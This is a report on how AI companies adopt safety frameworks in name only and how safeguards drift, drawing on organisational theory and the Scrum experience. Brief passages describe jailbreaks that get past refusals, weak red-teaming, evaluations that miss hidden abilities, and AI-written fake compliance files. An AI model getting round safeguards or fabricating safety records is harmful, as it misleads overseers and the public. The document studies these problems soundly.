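# Safety measures in name only: how AI companies adopt safety practices and how the practices drift from their design

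## Background: safety measures adopted in name only

Nominal adoption means taking on a practice's name and visible parts, such as its documents, job titles and meetings, without the part meant to make it effective. Managers know it from agile software methods, where a team can hold the prescribed daily meeting and otherwise work as before. Since 2023, many companies that build advanced AI have published policies on how they will keep their most capable models from causing severe harm. Critics now charge that these policies are also nominal and govern the companies' conduct much less than a reader would suppose, either because the policies never had the part meant to make them effective, or because that part weakened in use or the company later removed it.

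### What the companies have promised

The central document is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most frameworks deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own. A framework usually contains capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. A safeguard is a measure that limits the harm a model can do, such as filtering its answers, monitoring its users, or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Many frameworks add a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards are not ready. When a company releases a model, it normally also publishes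 a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

Most of these measures began as voluntary public commitments, although California's SB 53 and a few other laws now require parts of them. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the eight promises in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They agreed, among other things, to let independent experts test their systems before release, to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. That September the White House (2023) announced that eight more companies had joined. None of the promises named a level of danger at which a company would have to withhold a model.

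The Seoul commitments of May 2024 filled that gap, at least on paper. Sixteen companies, from OpenAI and Google to Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They kept the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly. By December 2025, four more companies had signed and twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that helped to devise such frameworks.

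### How a rule can fail

At its simplest, a framework is a rule that if a model reaches ability X, the company applies safeguard Y or stops. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea from 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) with the example of a model that can advise a novice on building a weapon of mass destruction. Under such a rule, a company might commit to two safeguards if one of its models can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. It would add filters that a determined user cannot get past, and store the weights where thieves cannot reach them. It would neither release the model nor train a stronger one until it had done both.

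The company first has to find out whether a model has the ability. It cannot run the experiment that would settle this, because a successful participant would have made a real weapon. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer describes substitutes: laboratory trials with harmless stand-ins, trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model, and, cheapest and most common when he wrote, plain questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on the questions probably can't replace an expert, but one that does well may only have memorised similar material. Even a bad result is weak evidence unless the testers tried hard, since different prompts, further training or extra tools can reveal an ability that a casual test misses. The imaginary company could therefore stay below its threshold for a long time by testing without much effort.

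Even serious testing may not settle whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported this problem when it announced version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but an extensive laboratory trial had not shown convincingly that the risk was high. Anthropic had applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution.

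Users can often get past a model's refusals with a "jailbreak", a pattern of dialogue that gets round its training, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. A company therefore hires a red team to attack its safeguards, and treats them as good enough if the attackers fail. But attackers with two days and no inside knowledge will fail quite often. Bengio and colleagues warn that red teams frequently miss flaws, particularly when they have little access or few resources.

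Stopping is the expensive part of the commitment. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Without such conditions, a company whose safeguards are late may be able to continue without breaking its own rules. Even with them, somebody has to decide that the conditions have been met, and in the imaginary company that decision falls to the executives whose product would be delayed.

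### Four forms

The company's rule can turn out empty in four ways, each of which leaves different traces.

A company may adopt only the label from the start, publishing the framework and appointing a safety officer but never building the tests or paying for the filters. A detailed framework doesn't rule this out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve frameworks, raises the possibility that companies behind the frontier can publish ambitious documents more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. The study's scores could also mean that the leading companies have something to learn from the rest, and reading the frameworks alone can't settle which interpretation is right.

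Drift in daily use starts with a rule that people follow at first. Suppose the filters go live and block some legitimate vaccine researchers, so a sales manager asks for an exemption. That request is sensible, and so are the ones that follow, but a year later the filters cover only half the traffic, even though nobody decided on that. Scholars of organisations call this distance between the written rule and daily work a policy–practice gap. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic, lists customers' requests for exemptions among the things the company has to deal with in running its filters against chemical and biological weapons. He also describes how public reporting can discourage drift. Anthropic had published a report on these safeguards, and when someone proposed to loosen them, colleagues often pointed out that the next update would have to explain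 why.

A company can also rewrite a rule when it becomes inconvenient. Suppose a model has crossed the framework's threshold, but the required filters are six months away. The company publishes a new version that raises the threshold or changes "we will stop" to "we will consider stopping", and on release day it is in full compliance. Detecting this requires comparing the company's conduct with earlier versions as well as the current one. There can be many versions to check. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, goes back to September 2023.

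A company can comply fully with a rule without reducing risk. Scholars call this a means–ends gap, and it is the hardest failure to see because no rule has been broken. Suppose a company's rule requires a model to reach a certain score on a safety benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, before release. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined what such scores measure. It combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability into one capability score per model, then checked how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks. For MT-Bench, a common test of how well a model's answers suit human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%, higher than the 67.5% average correlation among the ability tests themselves. A company could thus satisfy a rule based on MT-Bench by training a bigger model and doing no safety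 work. The bigger model might still be safer, since a more capable system may cause fewer accidents, but the score is poor evidence either way. The same gap can arise without a benchmark, since, as Karnofsky observes, staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may try to meet its letter rather than its spirit.

### Drift or reasonable adaptation

Companies have good reasons to change their safety practices, and a framework left unchanged since 2023 would itself be worrying. A change is drift, rather than adaptation, if the measure no longer serves its original purpose. Suppose the imaginary company's rule requires two weeks of attacks by a human red team before each release. If the company switches to automated attacks that find more vulnerabilities, it departs from the rule's wording but still serves its purpose. If it keeps the two weeks of human attacks but moves them to the month after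 release, the exercise looks the same in every report but no longer protects the first users.

The test comes from research on how clinics and social services adopt treatments that have worked in trials. *The FRAME* (2019), a scheme for recording changes to such treatments, distinguishes changes that preserve the core elements a treatment needs to work from those that do not. *The core functions and forms paradigm throughout EPIS* (2024) makes a related distinction between fidelity to a treatment's protocol and fidelity to its purpose. A manager with good intentions can still deliberately remove an essential feature.

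People often do not know which feature of a practice is essential. *Fidelity-consistency and deliberateness of modifications in parenting programs* (2024) reports that little is generally known about which components of psychosocial programmes cause which results. Even less is probably known about AI safeguards, because the catastrophes they are meant to prevent have not happened, so there are no outcomes to count.

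People may also disagree about what the measure was for. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework with a version that has no pause commitment. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions presented the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, replies that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He says the policy was meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, test practices that regulators could adopt, and build agreement about the risks. In his view, the threat of a pause had begun to work against those goals because it put "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he does not think they made unreasonable calls. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Responsible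 Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on with its employees' encouragement, but he gives the company credit for saying so openly.

The two men are judging different functions. It seems fairer to judge a measure by the purpose the company published when it made the promise, because almost any change can pass if the company may restate the purpose afterwards. By that standard, the revision preserved the existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse but not the promise to stop. That promise had been weaker than it looked, because an escape clause already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, think the change makes the release of models with unacceptable risks more likely, but on balance they still prefer it to a commitment that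 the company would not follow in practice.

### Safety-washing

Safety-washing is misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company puts safety first. The word is modeled on "greenwashing". The standard example of greenwashing is a hotel that asks guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet and saves on laundry. Ren and colleagues use "safety-washing" more narrowly, for gains in general ability that researchers or companies present as gains in safety. Nominal adoption and safety-washing often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, a company whose filters lapse without anyone there noticing has drifted from its safety practice, and it begins to mislead people when it continues to advertise the filters.

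A serious objection to the term "safety-washing" is that people can use it to attack anyone who ranks the dangers of AI differently. Nobody agrees on the right approach to AI safety, and even Ren and colleagues describe the field as poorly defined. A researcher who finds the arguments about human extinction flimsy might work on stopping medical models from harming patients. She would be right to say that she works on AI safety, but a colleague who fears extinction may see her team's work as being for show. Environmental claims are easier to check because inspectors can measure a factory's emissions, though experts also argue about what helps the climate.

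A company's safety measures are much easier to judge against its own rules. People who disagree about whether pathogens are the right thing to worry about can still see when a company has released a model without the filters it promised to have in place first. The Seoul signatories accepted this kind of check when they agreed to set thresholds clear enough for someone to tell when a model has crossed them.

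Comparing a company's conduct with its promises is an incomplete test of its safety practices, because a company can comply fully with a useless rule. The test also favors companies that promise the least. A company with a vague framework, or none, has nothing to break, while one that made a demanding commitment to pause can be found in breach. Anthropic says it could have escaped its own difficulty by defining its future safeguards so that compliance was easy. That would have undermined the spirit of the policy, but the company would still have passed the test. A broken rule also doesn't prove that a company intended to mislead. Outsiders can seldom check compliance at all. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because companies publish little and partly because there is no standard third-party audit of compliance.

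## Theory: why organisations adopt a label and why practice drifts

Outsiders who can't check whether a company follows its safety rules have to judge it by what they can see, such as its documents, job titles and published procedures. Sociologists have studied the effects of this since the 1970s, mostly in schools, hospitals and personnel departments, and their theories explain why an organisation might adopt a measure largely for show. Accident researchers have a separate explanation for how a measure that people once took seriously can gradually weaken without anyone deciding to drop it.

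### Structures that win approval

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why nearly every organisation builds a formal structure of rules, departments and organisation charts if that structure doesn't control the work. Researchers kept finding organisations that broke their own rules and never carried out their own decisions, which didn't fit the usual explanation that formal structure coordinates work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan argued that the structure gives an organisation legitimacy. People inside and outside accept an organisation with the right structure as proper and competent, and they continue to fund it, work for it and trust it.

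Meyer and Rowan call the beliefs behind such structures "myths", though the beliefs need not be false. People take it for granted that a sensible organisation has, say, a safety department, whether or not anyone has checked what safety departments achieve. An organisation without one looks negligent, which can cost it money in insurance premiums and legal liabilities. Building owners therefore need No Smoking signs "regardless of their enforcement". Companies commission economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes, so that a manager whose plan fails can show investors that he followed a prudent procedure. An AI company could use its safety framework in the same way after an accident.

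A rule that looks good in general may not fit a particular job, as when a compulsory curriculum doesn't suit a school's pupils. The school could refuse to teach it and lose support, or admit that it makes no sense and lose the approval that came with it. It could also promise reform, but that concedes that the present arrangement is inadequate. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations more often keep the structure and let the work depart from it, which they call decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals and don't check their work closely. Goals become vague and organisations stop keeping information about results, so a hospital has figures for how many patients it treated but not how many it cured. Inspections become a formality, because a thorough one would document the gap between the structure and the work.

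Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and governments usually accept credentials at face value, partly because inspecting them closely would imply that somebody is incompetent or dishonest. Meyer and Rowan do not regard any of this as fraud. People who believe in an organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make it work in practice, and the theory leaves open whether decoupled organisations do better or worse overall.

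The theory applies best where results are hard to judge, and a school leaver's education is harder to inspect than a car. An AI company's customers soon find out whether a new model writes good code, so the company can't pretend about that for long. But they can't find out whether thieves could steal the model's weights, or how much the model would help someone make a pathogen. If Meyer and Rowan are right, practice should differ from the documents more in the company's safety department than in its product team.

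Their article proposed and illustrated hypotheses but did not test them, and later fieldwork suggests a more complicated account. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the company, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes developed without anyone planning it. A gap between a company's framework and its conduct is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of what its managers intended.

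*Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game*, a theoretical paper, argues that policymakers often promote a practice as a ritual and silently expect organisations to understand it as one. Most of the research on this subject assumes instead that policymakers mean what they say. If the paper is right, a company that publishes a safety framework and does little else might have given a government all that it wanted.

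### When the law is vague

A law can encourage nominal adoption if its requirements are unclear. The US Civil Rights Act banned discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. But *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode about the sociologist Lauren Edelman, explains that the Act never clearly defined discrimination. Employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant.

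*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) describes how managers wrote antidiscrimination policies and personnel manuals and set up diversity training. Almost every American company now has such policies. Edelman accepts that they are some progress, but women and minorities are still underrepresented, especially in senior jobs, and tend to earn less. The policies still came to be seen as a sign of compliance, first within companies and then among lawyers for both employers and employees. Judges began to infer fair treatment from the presence of a policy without asking whether it worked. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues) calls this process "legal endogeneity", meaning that the law gets its meaning from the companies it is supposed to regulate.

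Unequal pay has many causes, so its persistence is weak evidence that the policies were empty. The argument about judges is stronger, because researchers can read judges' published reasons. It also bears directly on AI. Karnofsky says one of the original purposes of Anthropic's framework was to test practices that regulators could later adopt. This is a good way to make law when a practice works, because a company has already tried it. But legislators could also write an empty practice into law, and a court that checks only whether a company has a framework would not notice that the practice is empty.

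### Following the rule and missing the goal

Precise rules enforced by inspectors are the obvious remedy, and organisations already face many more of them than they did in 1977. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that demands for accountability and transparency have pushed organisations to follow their policies, and that the more common and more serious problem is now the means–ends gap, where it is unclear whether following a policy serves its purpose. They expect an organisation with this gap to develop an ever more complicated internal structure, reform itself perpetually and divert resources from its core goals. The many versions of Anthropic's framework would fit the prediction about reform, but they would also fit a company that was learning from experience.

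Wijen (2014) argues in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that closing the policy–practice gap can widen the means–ends gap. His main examples are voluntary sustainability standards, such as those behind the Fairtrade label. A shopper can't tell from a bar of chocolate whether a child picked the cocoa. Even an expert may struggle to say which farming practices reduce poverty, because the causes interact and what works in one region fails in another. Wijen calls such a field opaque. Farmers may break the rules because they overlook a problem, don't know how to solve it, or would rather not solve it and expect nobody to notice.

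The people who run a standard respond sensibly by writing concrete rules that are the same for everyone, rewarding those who comply, punishing those who don't, and teaching a single set of best practices. Compliance rises, but the rules now fit many local situations badly. For example, a flat ban on child labour is easy to check, but in a very poor region it can reduce a family's income and so the children's chances of going to school, as many small farmers told critics of Fairtrade. Wijen suggests that limiting children's hours and tasks and requiring employers to provide schooling might serve the children better. An inspector would find compliance with those rules much harder to verify. The critics also reported that Fairtrade had strengthened exploitative local cocoa bosses by insisting that small farmers join cooperatives.

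AI safety is at least as opaque as cocoa farming, since nobody can yet measure it well. Suppose a regulator requires every company to ask each new model the same 500 biology questions and add safeguards if it scores above a fixed threshold. Anyone can check whether a company has complied. But once almost every model scores above the threshold, as happened with Anthropic's quick biology tests, the score no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and the staff who administer the test have less time to develop one that would. The regulator could instead require "adequate testing", which would let conscientious companies keep their tests up to date but would also let careless ones do hardly any testing.

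Wijen thinks standard setters can ease this dilemma but not escape it. They can work out a rule's side effects before imposing it, and combine a few universal principles with separate rules for different settings. They can also select and train members who share the goal, since people who care about the goal need fewer rules. All these measures rely on somebody's judgement, which outsiders hesitated to trust in the first place.

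His argument is conceptual, and the farming examples illustrate it but don't prove it. Research on whether sustainability standards work is inconclusive. Some studies find benefits, while others find modest effects, no effect or a negative relationship. He also limits the trade-off to opaque fields, unlike athletics, where strict drug tests don't interfere with fair competition. Parts of AI safety may be more like athletics than cocoa. An auditor can establish who has access to a model's weights, so a strict rule about access probably has little downside. The case for flexibility is stronger for dangerous abilities, because nobody yet knows which test is right.

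### Drift that nobody chose

The discussion so far has covered rules that organisations adopt and then either ignore or follow to little effect. Accident researchers are more interested in rules that people follow at first and then gradually stop following. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave the best-known account of this in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured staff as shifting among many possible ways of doing their jobs, within three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if they cross the first, the workload becomes more than people will bear if they cross the second, and they have an accident if they cross the third.

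Managers ask for cheaper and faster work to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do the work so that they aren't overloaded. Both pressures move them towards the boundary beyond which accidents happen, which is the hardest limit to see. Managers notice when the company is losing money, and workers notice when they are tired, but they may not know that they are close to an accident until they have one. Safety campaigns counteract these pressures only while they last.

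Extra layers of protection can hide drift towards the boundary of safe operation. If a plant has four safeguards and someone skips one, nothing happens, because the other three still work. They reasonably conclude that the safeguard was unnecessary, while others are drawing the same conclusion about the other three. Rasmussen therefore doubted that fighting each departure from procedure would help much. He preferred to make the boundary visible and teach people to recognise and cope with it.

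This could happen at an AI company. Staff at AI companies describe pressure to release, and a team under that pressure might cut the time it spends attacking a model's safeguards from two weeks to one. If no disaster follows, one week becomes normal. But disasters would have been rare after two weeks of attacks as well, so the team has learned almost nothing about whether the second week mattered.

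Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, showed in *Friendly Fire* (2000) how drift in separate groups can combine. In April 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. Snook found that several groups had adapted the written procedures to suit their own work, and that no single reckless person or broken machine explained the accident. Helicopter crews, for instance, routinely stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters after the helicopters entered the no-fly zone. Snook called this slow separation of practice from written procedure "practical drift". The local habits worked well while the groups had little to do with one another, but when the groups suddenly had to depend on one another, each assumed that the others were still following the original rules.

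An AI company that relies on several safeguards has the same weakness. The team that runs its filters may allow more exemptions because it thinks another team is monitoring the exempt users closely. The monitoring team may have cut back because it thinks the filters stop nearly everything. Each decision is defensible on its own, and an auditor who interviewed only one team would probably approve.

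A safety practice can also lose its purpose while people do more of it. In *Safety Work Versus the Safety of Work* (2019), Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish what an organisation does in the name of safety, such as audits, meetings and risk assessments, from whether its operations are safe. Some of this work changes the physical conditions of a job, but much of it serves other purposes, including showing employees that the company cares, reassuring regulators and customers, and maintaining the safety system itself. Accidents are too rare for most organisations to learn which activities prevent them, so an activity can survive for years because it serves these other purposes. An AI company's system card, for example, could grow longer with each release without the extra pages changing any decision.

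### When pretending pays

Drift needs no decision, but a company that adopts only the label from the start may have made a calculation. The following model of it is illustrative, and the numbers are invented. Nominal adoption is the cheaper choice when

cost of the imitation + (chance of detection × loss if found out) < cost of the real measure.

Suppose that an imitation costs 5, the real measure costs 100, and a company loses 300 in fines, customers and reputation if outsiders discover the imitation. The imitation saves 95, so it is cheaper on average as long as the chance of detection is below 95/300, or about 32%. The table shows how this limit changes when each number is varied separately.

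| Change | Imitation | Real measure | Loss if found out | Pretending is cheaper below a detection chance of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100 | 300 | 32% |
| Paperwork becomes free | 0 | 100 | 300 | 33% |
| The real measure becomes cheaper | 5 | 40 | 300 | 12% |
| The loss is smaller | 5 | 100 | 90 | 100% (it always pays) |

Making the paperwork free makes little difference here, because it was already cheap. The danger is greater where convincing documents used to be expensive. Suppose that a thin file costs 5 and inspectors see through it half the time. Pretending with a thin file then costs 155 on average, including penalties, which is more than the real measure costs. Inspectors catch only 20% of thick files full of plausible test records and meeting notes, but each one takes so much skilled labour that it costs 60. The average cost of pretending with a thick file is 120, so the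 company still does better to install the real safeguard.

If an AI system can write the thick file for 1, the average cost of pretending falls from 120 to 61, and the company saves 39 by not installing the safeguard. To deter companies from faking thick files, inspectors previously had to catch more than about 13% of the fakes, but now they have to catch 33%. A detailed file used to be some evidence that the company had done the work, because the file took effort to write, and AI writing removes that evidence. This assumes that an honest company saves little from AI writing, because its records come out of work it is doing anyway. If it had also been spending 60 on writing, its total would fall to 41, and honesty would still cost less than pretending.

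AI can also help inspectors. It can search a long file for contradictions or compare it with a computer's activity logs, and if it makes the safeguards themselves cheaper to build, companies have less to gain from pretending. But an inspector who sees only the file may be comparing one fabricated record with another. Work that inspectors can observe directly is harder to fake. Wijen cites the Fair Labor Association, which sends outside auditors on unannounced visits to clothing and footwear factories. He also lists common weaknesses of auditing, including predictable visits and conflicts of interest. A trial with pollution auditors in India found that they reported more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

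The model treats the company as one person with one budget, although the executive who saves 95 this year may have left before the loss arrives. It also leaves out accidents that the real measure would prevent. If these would have cost the company 40 on average, the limit falls from 32% to about 18%. Harm to outsiders lowers the limit only if the company has to pay for it. The model further assumes that the real measure works and that an inspector can tell it from an imitation, which is doubtful in AI safety. Many people who work on safety would also refuse to fake a measure, no matter how much money was at stake.

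### How talk can turn into practice

Rival theories hold that an organisation may gradually begin to act on a promise it made for show. *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for banks that finance large projects such as dams and pipelines. A bank could sign mainly to protect its reputation. After it signed, campaigners could quote its promises back to it, and its own staff began to treat the standard as a real belief of the bank's. Backing out became embarrassing, and a bank that had meant to change little could gradually do more. The title's "moral entrapment" and "creeping commitment" refer to this process.

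Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen go further in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), an essay on corporate social responsibility. They argue that companies should sometimes profess ideals they don't yet meet, because describing an ideal in public can help employees work towards it. If critics punish companies every time they fall short of what they say, companies may learn to promise only what they already do. AI companies could respond to such criticism in the same way.

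Wijen cites research reviews which concluded that symbolic adoption tends to become substantive over time, and that gaps between policy and practice became rare where training had already made an ethics code part of daily work. He adds that it would be naive to expect a company with purely commercial motives to come to believe in the practices it adopts. The evidence is still thin, and de Bree and Stoopendaal observe in *De- and Recoupling and Public Regulation* (2018) that scholars have studied decoupling widely since the late 1970s but know little about the reverse.

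Meyer and Rowan expect the gap between words and conduct to be stable because everyone has reasons not to examine it, while the rival theories predict that it will be unstable because someone keeps drawing attention to it. Either can be right about a given company, depending on whether anyone inside or outside it is able and willing to object. Anthropic provides a small example of each outcome. Its published report on safeguards gave employees an argument against loosening them, according to Karnofsky, but its promise to pause did not bind the company, which withdrew it. A company can narrow the gap by improving its conduct or by weakening its promises, so a smaller gap is not always a sign of more safety.

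### Conditions to test

If these theories are right, nominal adoption, drift or a means–ends gap should be more common under the first ten of these conditions and less common under the last.

1. Outsiders can read a company's documents but cannot observe its work.
2. The company chooses or pays its inspectors, or knows when they are coming.
3. The rule is vague and the company decides what counts as compliance. Courts and regulators should then come to accept the usual documents as proof.
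4. The rule is strict, but nobody can measure its effect on safety. Compliance should be high and the benefit small.
5. The real measure costs far more than an imitation, and the expected penalty does not make up the difference.
6. The company adopted the measure under outside pressure, and few people inside believe in it.
7. Staff are under pressure to save money or time, and they have gone for a long time without a visible accident.
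8. Several teams depend on one another's safeguards but seldom check them.
9. AI makes convincing paperwork almost free, and reviewers see little else.
10. The authorities that asked for the measure would be satisfied with a ceremony.
11. The promise is public and specific, employees or critics hold the company to it, and withdrawing it would be costly. In this case even a promise that began as talk should gain substance.

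## Agile software methods as the comparison case

Agile software methods are a good case for studying adoption in name only because their designers published the purpose of each part, a great many companies adopted the methods, and several of the designers later criticized the results. Most of the evidence concerns Scrum, the most popular of these methods.

### What each part is for

Software teams used to plan a whole project at the start. They collected the requirements, then designed, wrote and tested the system, so a customer could wait years to learn that it was the wrong one. In 2001 seventeen critics of this approach met at Snowbird, Utah, and wrote the *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (Beck, Beedle and colleagues, 2001). They ranked people above processes, working software above thorough documentation, collaboration above contracts, and adapting above keeping to a plan.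 The accompanying *Principles behind the Agile Manifesto* makes working software the main measure of progress and calls for teams to organise themselves and regularly adjust how they work.

Ken Schwaber and Jeff Sutherland developed Scrum in the early 1990s, before they signed the manifesto, and they define it in *The Scrum Guide* (2020). Teams work in "sprints" of a month or less. Suppose six people are building an appointment system for a hospital. One of them, the product owner, keeps a list of everything the system might need, with the most important items first. At the start of a two-week sprint, the developers estimate the size of the top items and decide how many they can finish. They might build online cancellation and leave text-message reminders for later. They make this choice because they know best how fast they work.

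During the sprint, the team meets for 15 minutes a day to check its progress and adjust the plan. By the end, it needs working software that meets an agreed standard of quality. Anything that falls short goes back on the list, so the team can't report that a project is 90% complete when none of it runs.

The team then shows its work to users and other interested people in a sprint review, and their reactions can change the list. If patients keep cancelling by accident, the team may fix that before working on the reminders. In a separate meeting, the retrospective, the team discusses how it works together. If it always rushes testing on the last day, it can decide to test earlier. A scrum master coaches the team and removes obstacles.

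### Meetings without authority

A manager can schedule all these meetings without giving up any control. Ron Jeffries, another signatory of the manifesto, describes the result in *Dark Scrum*. Managers use the daily meeting to check up on everyone and hand out orders. At planning they tell the developers how much to build. The developers say they will try, and the managers take this as a promise. The developers then skimp on testing and design to keep up. At the review the managers criticise them for what they didn't finish. In the retrospective the developers ask for more time to test, and the managers refuse because the work is already late.

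Jeffries thinks these managers mean well. They know their old job, and a company can adopt meetings and job titles much more easily than it can let a team organise itself. He considers such abuses "almost inevitable" until people learn the principles behind Scrum.

Martin Fowler, also a signatory, gives an example in *The State of Agile Software in 2018* (2018). He visited a supposedly agile organisation where about six programmers were writing software for four users. The two groups had never spoken because the organisation didn't allow it. A product owner carried messages between them, and four different people had held that job within a year. A product owner should connect developers with users, but the organisation used the role to keep them apart.

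Fowler had already named the broader problem "semantic diffusion" in 2006. In the definition that *Semantic Journey of Agile* (2019) quotes, it happens when people coin a word with a good definition and the definition weakens as the word spreads. He was hopeful at the time, pointing out that terms such as "object-oriented" had recovered from the same problem, according to *Semantic Diffusion* (2026), a software developer's note. In March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison complained that it was happening to "vibe coding", which originally meant accepting a language model's code without reviewing it. People had begun to use the term for any code that a model writes.

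Once a label is popular, people may also stop discussing what it means. A colleague of Fowler's recalled that clients used to resist agile methods, so both sides had to discuss what the methods would involve. Later clients said they were already agile, but the consultants found them doing something quite different. Fowler partly blames the consulting industry, including himself, for imposing ready-made processes on teams that should choose their own.

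By 2018 almost every software project at the US Department of Defense was labelled agile. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB Guide* (2018), subtitled "Detecting Agile BS", gave officials ways to tell which projects really were. One warning sign is that no developer ever watches anyone use the software. Officials can also ask a team what it learned in its last three sprints and what it did in response. One wrong answer is "we are waiting to get approval from management". They can also ask whether the team may change the requirements after hearing from users, and whether it may change its own process. A team that merely holds the meetings would struggle to answer well. The guide is a draft, however, and gives no data on how reliably these questions identify projects that are agile in name only.

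### How often companies alter Scrum

Consultants see many projects that are in trouble, so their stories can't establish how common the problem is. Surveys can help, but vendors have run some of the best-known ones. About nine in ten respondents to the State of Agile survey say they use Scrum, but VersionOne, which ran the survey for years, sold software for managing agile projects and had an interest in high figures. *Catching up with Method and Process Practice* (Klünder, Hebig and colleagues, 2019), an academic study, analysed 732 survey answers from 46 countries and also found that Scrum was widely used, with about 82% of respondents using it at least to some extent. Schwaber, one of Scrum's inventors, has said that around 75% of the companies that claim to use Scrum don't really do so, but he was not reporting a measurement.

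Diebold, Ostberg and colleagues (2017), in *What Do Practitioners Vary in Using Scrum?*, interviewed one person at each of ten German companies. None of the companies followed the official Scrum guide completely, and only one came close. Half had a standard product owner. At one company the scrum master had come to do little more than organise meetings, and at another, senior staff chose the work for each sprint, a habit left over from an older hierarchy. But almost all the other teams chose their own work, and only two companies had dropped retrospectives or seldom held them. Teams seem to have kept more authority than Jeffries's account suggests.

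A survey in Poland allows a closer comparison of the parts. In *Exploring the Prevalence of Anti-patterns in the Application of Scrum*, Wróbel, Przała and Weichbroth asked 42 people in 2022 how often they had met various problems. The table gives the number of respondents for six of these problems. The other respondents answered "sometimes" or did not know.

| Problem | Never or rarely | Often or always |
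|---|---|---|
| Sprints are too long | 38 | 0 |
| The team doesn't meet every day | 37 | 2 |
| The product owner lacks authority | 29 | 6 |
| Others impose estimates on the team | 23 | 13 |
| Testing slips into the next sprint | 11 | 19 |
| Planned tasks remain unfinished | 3 | 28 |

The schedule stays closest to its design, although the daily meeting often runs over 15 minutes. The parts that take the most work drift furthest. Two-thirds of the respondents said that their teams often or always failed to finish what they had planned, though optimistic planning could explain some of that. Authority falls in between. These answers support the idea that practices drift less when they take less work, but give only weak support to the idea that companies withhold the parts that shift power. The researchers recruited a small sample through social media, and most respondents were developers, who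 may not know how much authority a product owner has.

Companies sometimes skip or alter even visible practices. In the Polish survey, 37% of those who answered said that sprints often or always ended without a demonstration of the work. Özkan and Özcan-Top (2022), in *Tailoring Choices Made in Scrum Projects*, reviewed 23 papers and found that companies altered the sprint review more often than any other meeting, while they seldom altered the sprint itself. A review is easy to hold, but it gives outsiders a chance to object to the work, which may be why some companies avoid it. The ranking is only suggestive, because it counts papers rather than companies, and only eight papers described altered meetings or sprints, including the study of ten German companies. Some companies also added steps, such as an extra internal review before the customer saw the work.

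For *Exploring ScrumBut* (2016), Eloranta, Koskimies and Mikkonen interviewed 18 teams in 11 companies and identified 14 potentially harmful departures from Scrum, each found in at least three teams. Because they were looking for harmful departures, their study can't show what share of all changes do harm. They also found more of these departures in larger companies and in companies with more experience of Scrum. Drift theory predicts more departures with experience, since practice has had longer to move away from the design, but the same pattern would appear if the experienced companies were also the larger ones.

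These studies may undercount teams that adopt agile practices in name only, because a researcher can easily ask whether a team holds retrospectives but would have to observe the team for months to learn whether the meetings change anything.

### Changes that help

Many companies alter Scrum for good reasons. In *Why and how is Scrum being adapted in practice*, Obwegeser and Hron (2021) reviewed the published research and sorted the reasons for such changes into nine groups, among them better performance and coordination between distant sites. They also identified seven general strategies for making the changes. Their earlier review of 31 studies, *Scrum in Practice*, had found seven reasons and six strategies. Both reviews rely on reported reasons, and few companies would report altering Scrum to keep managers in control.

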